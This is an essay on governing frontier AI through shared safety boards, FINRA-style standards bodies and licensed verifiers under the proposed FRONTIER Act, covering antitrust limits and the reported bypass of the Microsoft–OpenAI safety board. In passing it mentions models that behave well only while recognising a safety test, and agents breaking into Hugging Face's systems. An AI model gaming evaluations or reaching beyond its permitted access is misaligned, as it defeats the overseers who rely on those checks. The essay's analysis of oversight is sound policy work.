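Rivals find it easier to share information about a common opponent than about their own models' failures. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. Catching copiers protects all three companies' revenue, but a company that reports its own model's misbehavior mainly helps everyone else, so each would prefer the others to do it.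 Boards would probably have to make such reports compulsory.

Some findings are dangerous to share because they would help attackers as well as other boards, such as a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards. If each of five boards had a 2% chance of leaking that description in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%. Boards could instead share the type of failure and how to test for it, without the working method. That would be enough for another board to ask whether its own company had checked for the same flaw.

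Coordination is hardest with developers who refuse to join. Anthropic, in the essay Felstead discusses, warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It said a meaningful pause would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. A smaller agreement could still be useful. If the outsiders were six months behind, the members could spend roughly that long on safety work before losing their lead, or somewhat less if the outsiders learned from models the members had already released.

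### Competition law

Even if the boards solved all these problems, a joint delay might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal per se, without considering the justification. An agreement to hold back AI models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

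The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the delay. Felstead analyses a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions.

| Version | How a pause comes about | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
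|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, since there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to pause after a failed test | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause when any developer's model fails | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still limits another's output |
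| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

The measures that would help in the two-company game would also increase these legal risks. Promises, notification, inspections and penalties would provide assurance and enforcement, but, as Felstead observes, they would also prove to a court that competitors had made an agreement.

Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic risks from AI, which fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Private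 plaintiffs and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

Companies also have less guidance from the federal agencies than they used to. The agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and asked for comments in February 2026 on whether to replace them, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center. New guidelines could explain when the rule of reason would apply to a joint pause. A law requiring developers to stop at a given threshold would solve the problem more completely, because developers would not be conspiring by obeying it.

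In the meantime, boards could do quite a lot without agreeing to delay anything. One board could warn the others of a danger and explain how to test for it, and each could then decide for itself how to respond. Sharing information can still raise antitrust concerns, so a warning should leave out prices, customers and planned release dates. If several companies paused after receiving it, a plaintiff might allege a secret agreement, but Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination alone as a Section 1 violation.

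A company could not escape the law simply by having its board make the agreement. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the company's releases, so a court would probably treat the committee's promise to a rival's board as a promise by OpenAI.

### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up something close to a shared board years before the industry began planning a common standards body. In a document for the British government, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including through adversarial testing. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft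 then separately reviewed the model inside each product, where it could add further safeguards.

Microsoft and OpenAI had found a way to agree on thresholds and pool their evidence, which rival developers would struggle to do. Their circumstances were unusually favorable because Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI had much less to keep secret from Microsoft than from an ordinary competitor.

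Even so, Microsoft reportedly bypassed the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a 2024 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased, and that he had been told Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, but did nothing to stop a wider release.

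Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this. He said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first product based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

Later evidence mostly supports Kokotajlo's account of the test itself. At the Musk trial in May 2026, former OpenAI safety employee Rosie Campbell testified that GPT-4 had run in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A month earlier, the New Yorker had published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. It found that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which also reports that Microsoft first denied the test and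 then confirmed it.

Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. Campbell testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers called her as a witness against OpenAI, and The Mendocino Voice's (2026) account of her testimony does not mention India. Microsoft's explanation has also varied. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That could be true of the first tests even if Microsoft tested GPT-4 there two years later. Microsoft probably did test GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. The claim that the board found out and did nothing has less support, though Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

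OpenAI's nonprofit directors apparently learned of "the breach" in India by chance. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's account, in which an employee asked one director, Tasha McCauley, whether she knew about it. Altman had just briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. TechCrunch lists the episode among the warning signs that led them to dismiss him in 2023.

In another case, Microsoft seems to have overridden OpenAI more openly. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" replies before Bing's chatbot launched in February 2023, and that Microsoft launched it anyway. An approval process gives one partner very little assurance if the other can ignore it.

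A team can also skip a review by mistake. In April 2024 a Microsoft research group in Beijing published an open-source model, then withdrew it within hours because the team had "accidentally missed" the required safety testing. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep it. The Information, quoted by Slashdot, reported that Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. The report described the board as Microsoft's own, so it may not have been the joint board.

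A joint board would be harder to bypass if it controlled something a company needed for the release. For instance, OpenAI could have kept GPT-4's weights off any system serving Microsoft's customers until the board approved the test. The arrangement should apply even when a company is confident that a model is harmless. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, made a similar point at the trial about an allegation that Altman had released another model without a safety review. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

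### Several boards or one

Replacing the separate boards with a single one for the whole industry would hold every company to the same rule, but if that board made a mistake, it could be wrong about all of them at once.

If five developers have similar unsafe models, and each has its own board with an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving its model, there is a 41% chance that at least one unsafe model is approved. A single board that uses one method for all five might have a 10% chance of approving them all and a 90% chance of approving none. The average number of unsafe models approved is 0.5 in both cases, but with separate boards the chance that all five are approved is 1 in 100,000.

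The better arrangement therefore depends on the kind of harm. If one unsafe model would do nearly all the damage, as with a model that could help start a pandemic, a single board is safer. If the world could recover from one bad release but not from five at the same time, separate boards are safer. Separate boards also leave some companies' models in service when another company's model is found to be faulty, which would matter to hospitals or banks that rely on them.

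Several boards can also catch one another's errors. One board might discover that models recognise a popular safety test and behave well only while taking it. A board at another company that had approved a model because of that test could then review its decision. With a single board, perhaps nobody else would notice the error. But separate boards can correct each other only if they use different methods and share enough of their reasoning for others to find mistakes in it. Five boards that all accept the same test in private cost more than one board but are no more likely to find the test's flaws.

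Having two reviewers for the same model can also make each of them less careful. Schuett and colleagues raise this danger about adding any new layer of checks. If a careful reviewer misses 10% of unsafe models, two independent ones will together miss only 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 30%, the pair will miss 9%, almost as many as one careful reviewer would miss alone, at twice the cost.

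A sensible compromise would be to share warnings but keep the decisions separate. Any board that found a serious danger would tell the others, and each would have to re-examine its own company's model and publish its conclusion. Five boards would raise many false alarms, but a false alarm would lead to a few days of extra testing at the other companies instead of a blocked release. Because no company would promise to stop, the arrangement should carry much less antitrust risk than an agreement to pause. It would work well in a stag hunt, where a board mainly needs to know that its rivals are taking the same danger seriously, but in a prisoner's dilemma a company could read the warning, publish a reassuring conclusion and release its model anyway.

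## One standards body shared by the industry

Between June and September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic moved towards a single body that would set safety rules for all of them, so that no company would lose customers by being more careful than the others. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by its industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency.

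### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit, but most brokerage firms have to join it. Federal law requires them to belong to a self-regulatory organisation registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that oversees financial markets, and FINRA is the only one available. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people.

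FINRA's operating revenue in 2025 was $1.66 billion. Regulatory fees from members supplied 60% of it, and the rest came from charges for particular services and from work for other regulators. FINRA must file any new or changed fee with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Fines brought in less than $80 million, and FINRA spends them only on specific purposes such as investor education, so it doesn't rely on them to pay its staff.

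FINRA's board has 22 seats, with 11 reserved for public members, 10 for the industry and one for FINRA's chief executive. Public members may have no material business relationship with a brokerage firm. They outnumber the industry's representatives but lack a majority. Member firms elect seven of the industry representatives, in separate votes for small, medium and large firms, which stops the biggest banks from taking all seven seats. The board itself appoints the public members, some of whom have worked in the industry. In 2026 they included a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley.

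In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms, enough to reach each one about every three years. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns. It barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235, but suspended only four firms and expelled one.

The SEC oversees FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite them and examines how FINRA does its job. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

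FINRA's record as an enforcer is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that a former FINRA enforcement chief thinks fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none, though SLCG, a consultancy Kahn cites, thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may be inclined to find fault. One $26 million fine on Robinhood made up about a third of all FINRA's fines in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Robinhood's chief legal officer now sits on FINRA's board as an industry governor.

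### Google's proposal and Hassabis's plan

Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has studied AI governance, suggested in April 2026 that the government regulate frontier AI through a body like FINRA. Google adopted the structure that June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* and called it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board, and a federal agency would have the final veto.

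A company would have to join the FARO once it had developed a frontier model. At first, "frontier model" could mean any model whose training took at least 10^26 calculations. Google concedes that this threshold is a poor guide to risk, since a dangerous model can fall below it and a harmless one above, and wants to replace it with a test of capabilities.

The FARO would start with light checks. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, pay an auditor to check each year whether it had followed that framework, and vouch for its compliance before each major release. Audits against common standards would begin once those standards existed. The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could respond to their findings before they finished the report, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence.

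That is far less than the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter demanded in September. An auditor with a standard set of documents would probably have missed the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's own engineers failed to understand in May 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticises Google more broadly for helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The FARO would deal with threats to national security and public safety, while Google would leave matters such as jobs and children's use of chatbots mainly to existing law and separate policies.

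Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a more demanding plan on July 14. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a standards body under federal oversight that would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above a threshold counts as a frontier model.
2. Developers voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release.
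3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

The phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before release would still be taking part. Even the full 30 days is short, given that METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single question.

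The plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory review is also vague. Hassabis says compulsory review could follow quickly once the tests are "shown to be effective and robust", but does not say who would decide that or by when. If the companies had a say, they could keep finding reasons to wait. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary review but wanted a precise timetable for ending it.

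Hassabis's plan has two features that Google's paper lacked. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Without legal backing, though, a slowdown would carry the same antitrust risk as any other agreement to pause.

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. But industry leaders disagreed about what kind of body to create. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, like the regulator that certifies aircraft, while Altman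 wanted an international forum like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

### The White House draft

In July 2026 Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, for an AI regulator that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal. AI companies had complained about the government's improvised interventions, which in June had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily. It was unclear from the report what tests the new regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

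The SEC would have been an odd choice to supervise AI. Thomas notes that it has more experience than anyone of overseeing self-regulatory organisations, but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon. He would build a supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. But CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

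The plan then stalled. Stan, citing The Information, reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest public summary of The Information's story, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, because officials who already disliked the plan would have had powerful allies in Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

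### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies were already talking. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their discussions began before Amodei's public call in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. 李 lists four planned functions:

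- support outside testing of models before deployment
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the promises that developers have already made into specific practices
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

This work is useful because it could give auditors the standardised safety claims they now lack. But none of the four functions would let the standards body correct or stop a developer. Unless it gains the power to act against companies that ignore its standards, it will be less of an oversight board than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

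In September, the working group had still not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to CAISI. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources and wanted to add their own tests, which could improve coverage or duplicate CAISI's work. The group had not settled the membership rules either. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were expected to stay outside the first round. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

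金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former investor who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming the body's chief executive. The group had also discussed other candidates, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who led science policy in the Biden White House, but had not approached everyone on its list.

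Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Both know the subject well but would have a conflict of interest, because the authority would decide whether groups such as METR qualify as auditors and would set standards for OpenAI. They could recuse themselves from those decisions, but the field is so small that nearly every qualified candidate will have a similar conflict.

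By early December 2026 the companies had not publicly announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive.

### What FINRA has that a voluntary body lacks

The resemblance to FINRA is weakest where FINRA gets its power.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law | Voluntary review, later compulsory | Undecided |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
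| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the industry | Eventually, keeping a model off the US market | Not set out |

A brokerage firm that leaves FINRA has to give up most of its business, whereas an AI developer that left a voluntary body could release its model immediately. The developer would suffer some embarrassment and might face questions from a few large customers, but it would keep its product and revenue. A voluntary body therefore has to write rules that even its most reluctant major member will accept. If Google, for example, objected to a three-month review, the other two could drop the rule or lose Google.

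FINRA also has a supervisor that can act if FINRA does not. Thomas expects a self-regulatory organisation without that pressure to write one set of rules that meets the legal minimum and then stop. He would let the supervisor demand a rule on a given topic by a deadline and impose its own if the industry's answer was inadequate. This would give companies a good reason to write a serious rule themselves. The Standards Authority would face only the vague possibility of Congress or the White House acting later.

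The body's funding would also be less secure than FINRA's. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 engineers would cost $100 million a year before any spending on computing power. If three companies split that equally, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving, which no single firm can do to FINRA. Thomas would instead charge companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers.

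Even a compulsory AI body would struggle to copy some of FINRA's powers. FINRA can expel one of 3,200 firms without most investors ever noticing. Expelling one of three or four leading AI developers might deprive hospitals, banks and government departments of a system they use every day. The threat would be so drastic that the developer might not believe the body would carry it out.

FINRA ordinarily disciplines mainly individuals, and this may be its most useful feature to copy. Thomas suggests that each developer appoint safety officers, who would need a licence from the shared body to sign off on evaluations. An officer who signed a misleading report could lose the licence, and one who refused to sign could turn to a professional body outside the company. The scheme could start voluntarily, although a company could then employ someone without a licence.

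The government could strengthen a voluntary standards body without waiting for Congress. Thomas proposes that the president sponsor an agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a law that allows some cooperation between competitors without antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that met the body's standards. This would make leaving the body more expensive, though it would not bind a developer that could do without government contracts.

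### Five unresolved questions

Even with a law behind it, an AI body would face problems that FINRA does not. In their Council on Foreign Relations essay *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body based on FINRA could be reasonable, but that its success depends on the answers to five questions. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST, the US standards agency.

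One question about the body's independence is who pays for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings proved far too generous. It helps if public members outnumber industry members on the board, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests gradually change and pull the board away from the public interest. Some of FINRA's public governors have had long careers at brokerage firms, which shows how this could happen without anyone breaking a rule.

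The body's AI evaluators might discover a national security threat, such as a new way to attack a power grid, whereas a FINRA examiner might find that a broker cheated a customer. The body would also be a priority target for foreign spies because it would have early access to every leading developer's models. If intelligence agencies controlled it too tightly, it could become a branch of one of them. If they stayed away entirely, dangerous abilities might go unexamined until an adversary discovered them.

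The body would also need legitimacy, meaning that people outside the industry accept its judgments. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not trust standards from an American organisation that American companies pay for. The public may not trust it either if it tests for bioweapons but ignores jobs and privacy. Google hopes other countries will recognise the FARO's verdicts if America recognises theirs in return. When asked whether foreigners would trust such a scheme, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the leading companies should agree first and other countries could then sign up (Frazier and Walker, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). That would be quicker, but the countries that joined later would have had no part in writing the rules.

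Nguyen and colleagues treat access and talent as a single question, because a body needs both to find anything. Developers currently grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Most people who can test a frontier model well already work in the private sector.

The last question is measurement. FINRA's examiners can usually compare a trade that has already happened with a written rule. An AI body has to predict what a model will do for millions of users. Its tests become outdated as models improve, and the uncertainty in the results often goes unreported. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the body to certify a developer's processes and continuing monitoring rather than a one-time test score, and to acknowledge that its early findings are provisional.

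### Separating standards, infrastructure and evaluation

Nguyen and colleagues' main proposal is to give three jobs to different organisations with different sources of money.

| Job | Who would pay or do it |
|---|---|
| Define what "safe" and "tested" mean | Only neutral money, with nothing from AI companies |
| Build and maintain shared testing tools | AI companies, through an engineering body such as MLCommons |
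| Evaluate models | Public-interest institutions, such as RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights |

The separation would make it harder for a company to buy a favourable result. A developer could pay for better testing software without paying the people who decide what counts as a pass. To protect evaluators, Nguyen and colleagues propose a single multi-year agreement covering both funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. A similar clause might have helped Meta's Oversight Board before its funding fell.

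The proposal does not identify a neutral source of funding, and the obvious one, the government, may be slow, short of money or have its own political interests. It also does not specify who would act on bad evaluation results, since none of the three organisations would have the power to stop a release.

The Standards Authority, as reported, would differ from the proposal. The companies that have to meet its standards would set it up, and it might also run the tests. If its founders wanted to use part of the proposal, the easiest change would be to leave testing to outsiders and bar anyone paid by a developer from deciding what counts as a pass.

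### Would it shut out smaller and open-model developers?

Some people in the industry worry that the Standards Authority would become a barrier to competitors, according to 李. Three large companies would decide which models needed testing, and they would probably choose tests that suited their own methods. They could also afford reviews more easily, since a $5 million review would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 10% to the cost of a $50 million model.

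The usual reply is that small developers would be exempt. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, which would cover most startups and universities, and would give open-source developers seats on the board. Thomas adds that the cost of taking part is tiny compared with the cost of the computing power needed to train a frontier model. He would also have the government supervisor set the threshold, because established companies have an interest in choosing one that suits them. The Standards Authority would lack this safeguard because it would have no supervisor.

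The exemption offers limited reassurance because abilities that once required an enormous budget keep getting cheaper. Suppose the body decides in 2026 that a model able to run a serious cyberattack needs review. By 2028 a company with 30 employees might be able to build one. That company would have to go through review if the threshold stayed the same. But if the threshold rose with the best models, as Hassabis's regularly updated benchmarks might allow, the company would avoid review even though its model would have been dangerous enough to need it two years earlier.

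Better defences might justify raising the threshold for cyberattacks, but they would help less against a model that could design a pathogen. It seems right to keep the threshold fixed for the worst dangers and to have the larger companies pay for small developers' tests. This would cost those companies very little and would address much of the complaint about expense.

Open models are harder to cover because a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor how people use the model or stop them from removing its safeguards. If the shared standards require that kind of control, every open model will fail, however harmless it is. If the standards depend only on what a model can do once its safeguards are removed, open models will fail only if they are dangerous. Only the second rule is fair to open developers, although some of their best models would still fail it.

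Thomas proposes that the supervisor keep a public list of approved open models and pay for testing them. Companies that used a listed model would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards. Developers of foreign models would have no vote on the rules. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get an unapproved model. The list would mainly affect businesses, which account for most use.

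When Kevin Frazier asked about the danger of a "regulatory moat", Walker said that the designers should learn from existing bodies about board membership and incentives. He also argued for regulating a model's outputs rather than the science behind it, which would let a startup with an unfamiliar method pass. This is a good principle, but it doesn't determine who chooses the tests. A smaller developer would be better protected by elected seats for companies of its size, as FINRA has, and a right to appeal to someone outside the industry.

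### Can a private body hold this much power?

A law that made membership compulsory would solve several of these problems but raise a constitutional one. The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much government power Congress can hand to a private organisation, and FINRA has spent years defending itself against legal challenges based on it.

The main case began in March 2022, when FINRA fined the brokerage firm Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion. According to Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*, FINRA alleged that Alpine had misappropriated more than $54.5 million from customers. FINRA later tried to expel the firm through a faster procedure, under which the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, and Alpine sued.

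Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes Alpine's argument as a dilemma. If FINRA is private, Congress has given it too much public power with too little supervision. If it is really part of the government, it must follow the constitutional rules for government bodies, such as those on how officials are appointed.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that expelling Alpine without a chance of SEC review was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025). The court left the wider questions to a lower court, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Alpine has since lost again in the lower court and plans another appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. FINRA keeps its powers for now, but a private body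 probably has to let the government review its decision before it puts a company out of business.

The Standards Authority would avoid this problem as long as it stayed voluntary, because it would have no government power to misuse. A compulsory body under Hassabis's plan would face it, since blocking a frontier model could cost a developer billions of dollars.

An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that fixing the constitutional problem would undermine the reason for having a private body. Companies want one because it can move faster than a government agency, but close supervision brings approvals, appeals and delays. In the 1930s the SEC was supposed to keep its powers in reserve while the stock exchanges governed themselves. Congress gave it much more control in 1975, after self-regulation fell short, and today it supervises FINRA closely.

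The Cato Institute proposes several small private bodies instead of one. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks to the health department, while CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. The private bodies would write and run tests, but either only a government agency could block a release, or the agency would have to promptly review a private body's decision to block one before it took effect.

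Keeping the power to block in government hands seems right, because it answers the legal objection at its strongest point. Dividing the testing by subject is less convincing. A general-purpose model would have to satisfy every body, and each could block it by mistake. Two bodies might also each leave an incident to the other. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it was both a cyberattack and a failure to control an AI system.

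The law would have to specify what happens to the model during an appeal, whoever makes the decision. A brokerage firm can usually keep trading while the SEC reviews its case, and if the SEC upholds the expulsion, the firm closes a few months later than it otherwise would have. Some AI models could likewise stay available to a limited number of customers under extra safeguards. This wouldn't work for an open model, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

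## Licensed verifiers and the bodies that supervise them

A government could license several private verifiers and require each developer to hire one, rather than rely on a single body for the whole industry. Supporters call such a verifier an independent verification organization (IVO). Like an ordinary compliance auditor, an IVO checks whether a company has followed its own safety rules, but it also judges whether those rules keep the risk within acceptable bounds.

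The most detailed version of this design is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). The House sent the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. One cosponsor wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committee approval would not have guaranteed a floor vote, since none of the 11 bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according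 to Targeted News Service, so some details of the July text will probably change.

### Who would need a verifier

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers by size. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
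| Large frontier developer | Over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer has to meet both financial tests to move up a group. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion of investors' money on a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would therefore need no outside check. The revenue test is presumably meant to protect startups, but a company that can spend $20 billion does not need that protection.

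Dangerous models could also fall below the computing threshold as training becomes more efficient. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it.

### From licence to loss of licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system, which has five stages:

1. **Licence.** A would-be verifier submits a plan describing its tests, how it will prescribe corrections and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
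2. **Level of risk.** The Act sets one standard for every developer. A model's safeguards must be good enough that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
3. **Verification.** The verifier examines the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models the company uses only internally. It reports at least every six months.
4. **Monitoring.** If the verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.
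5. **Loss of licence.** The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of a verifier that loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or uses obsolete methods. A verifier also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

The standard of risk in the second stage is looser than it looks, because the Act sets no upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight. A model that would bring $200 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage of $100 billion is less than the benefits.

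Suppose a further safeguard would cost $1 billion and halve the risk. It would prevent $50 billion in expected damage, but the standard would not require it, because the benefits outweigh the risk even without it. A better standard would also require checking whether any remaining safeguard is worth its cost.

The result also depends heavily on estimates that nobody can make precisely. A verifier that put the chance of disaster at 3% would expect $300 billion in damage and fail the same model. Both verifiers could be competent and honest, but the developer would much prefer to hire the one that would pass its model.

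### What a bad report leads to

The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so managers cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections. The verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary the verifier's opinion and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

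A bad report does not automatically suspend a model. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. The response is much weaker if the danger is serious but not imminent. The developer could promise to improve its monitoring next year, and the model could stay on sale even if the verifier called that plan inadequate.

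The Act sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that fail to hire a verifier, refuse it access, miss a reporting deadline or mislead the government about their response, but not for those that openly reject the verifier's advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap. Congress could close it more reliably by requiring developers either to make a correction or to persuade the Under Secretary that it is unnecessary.

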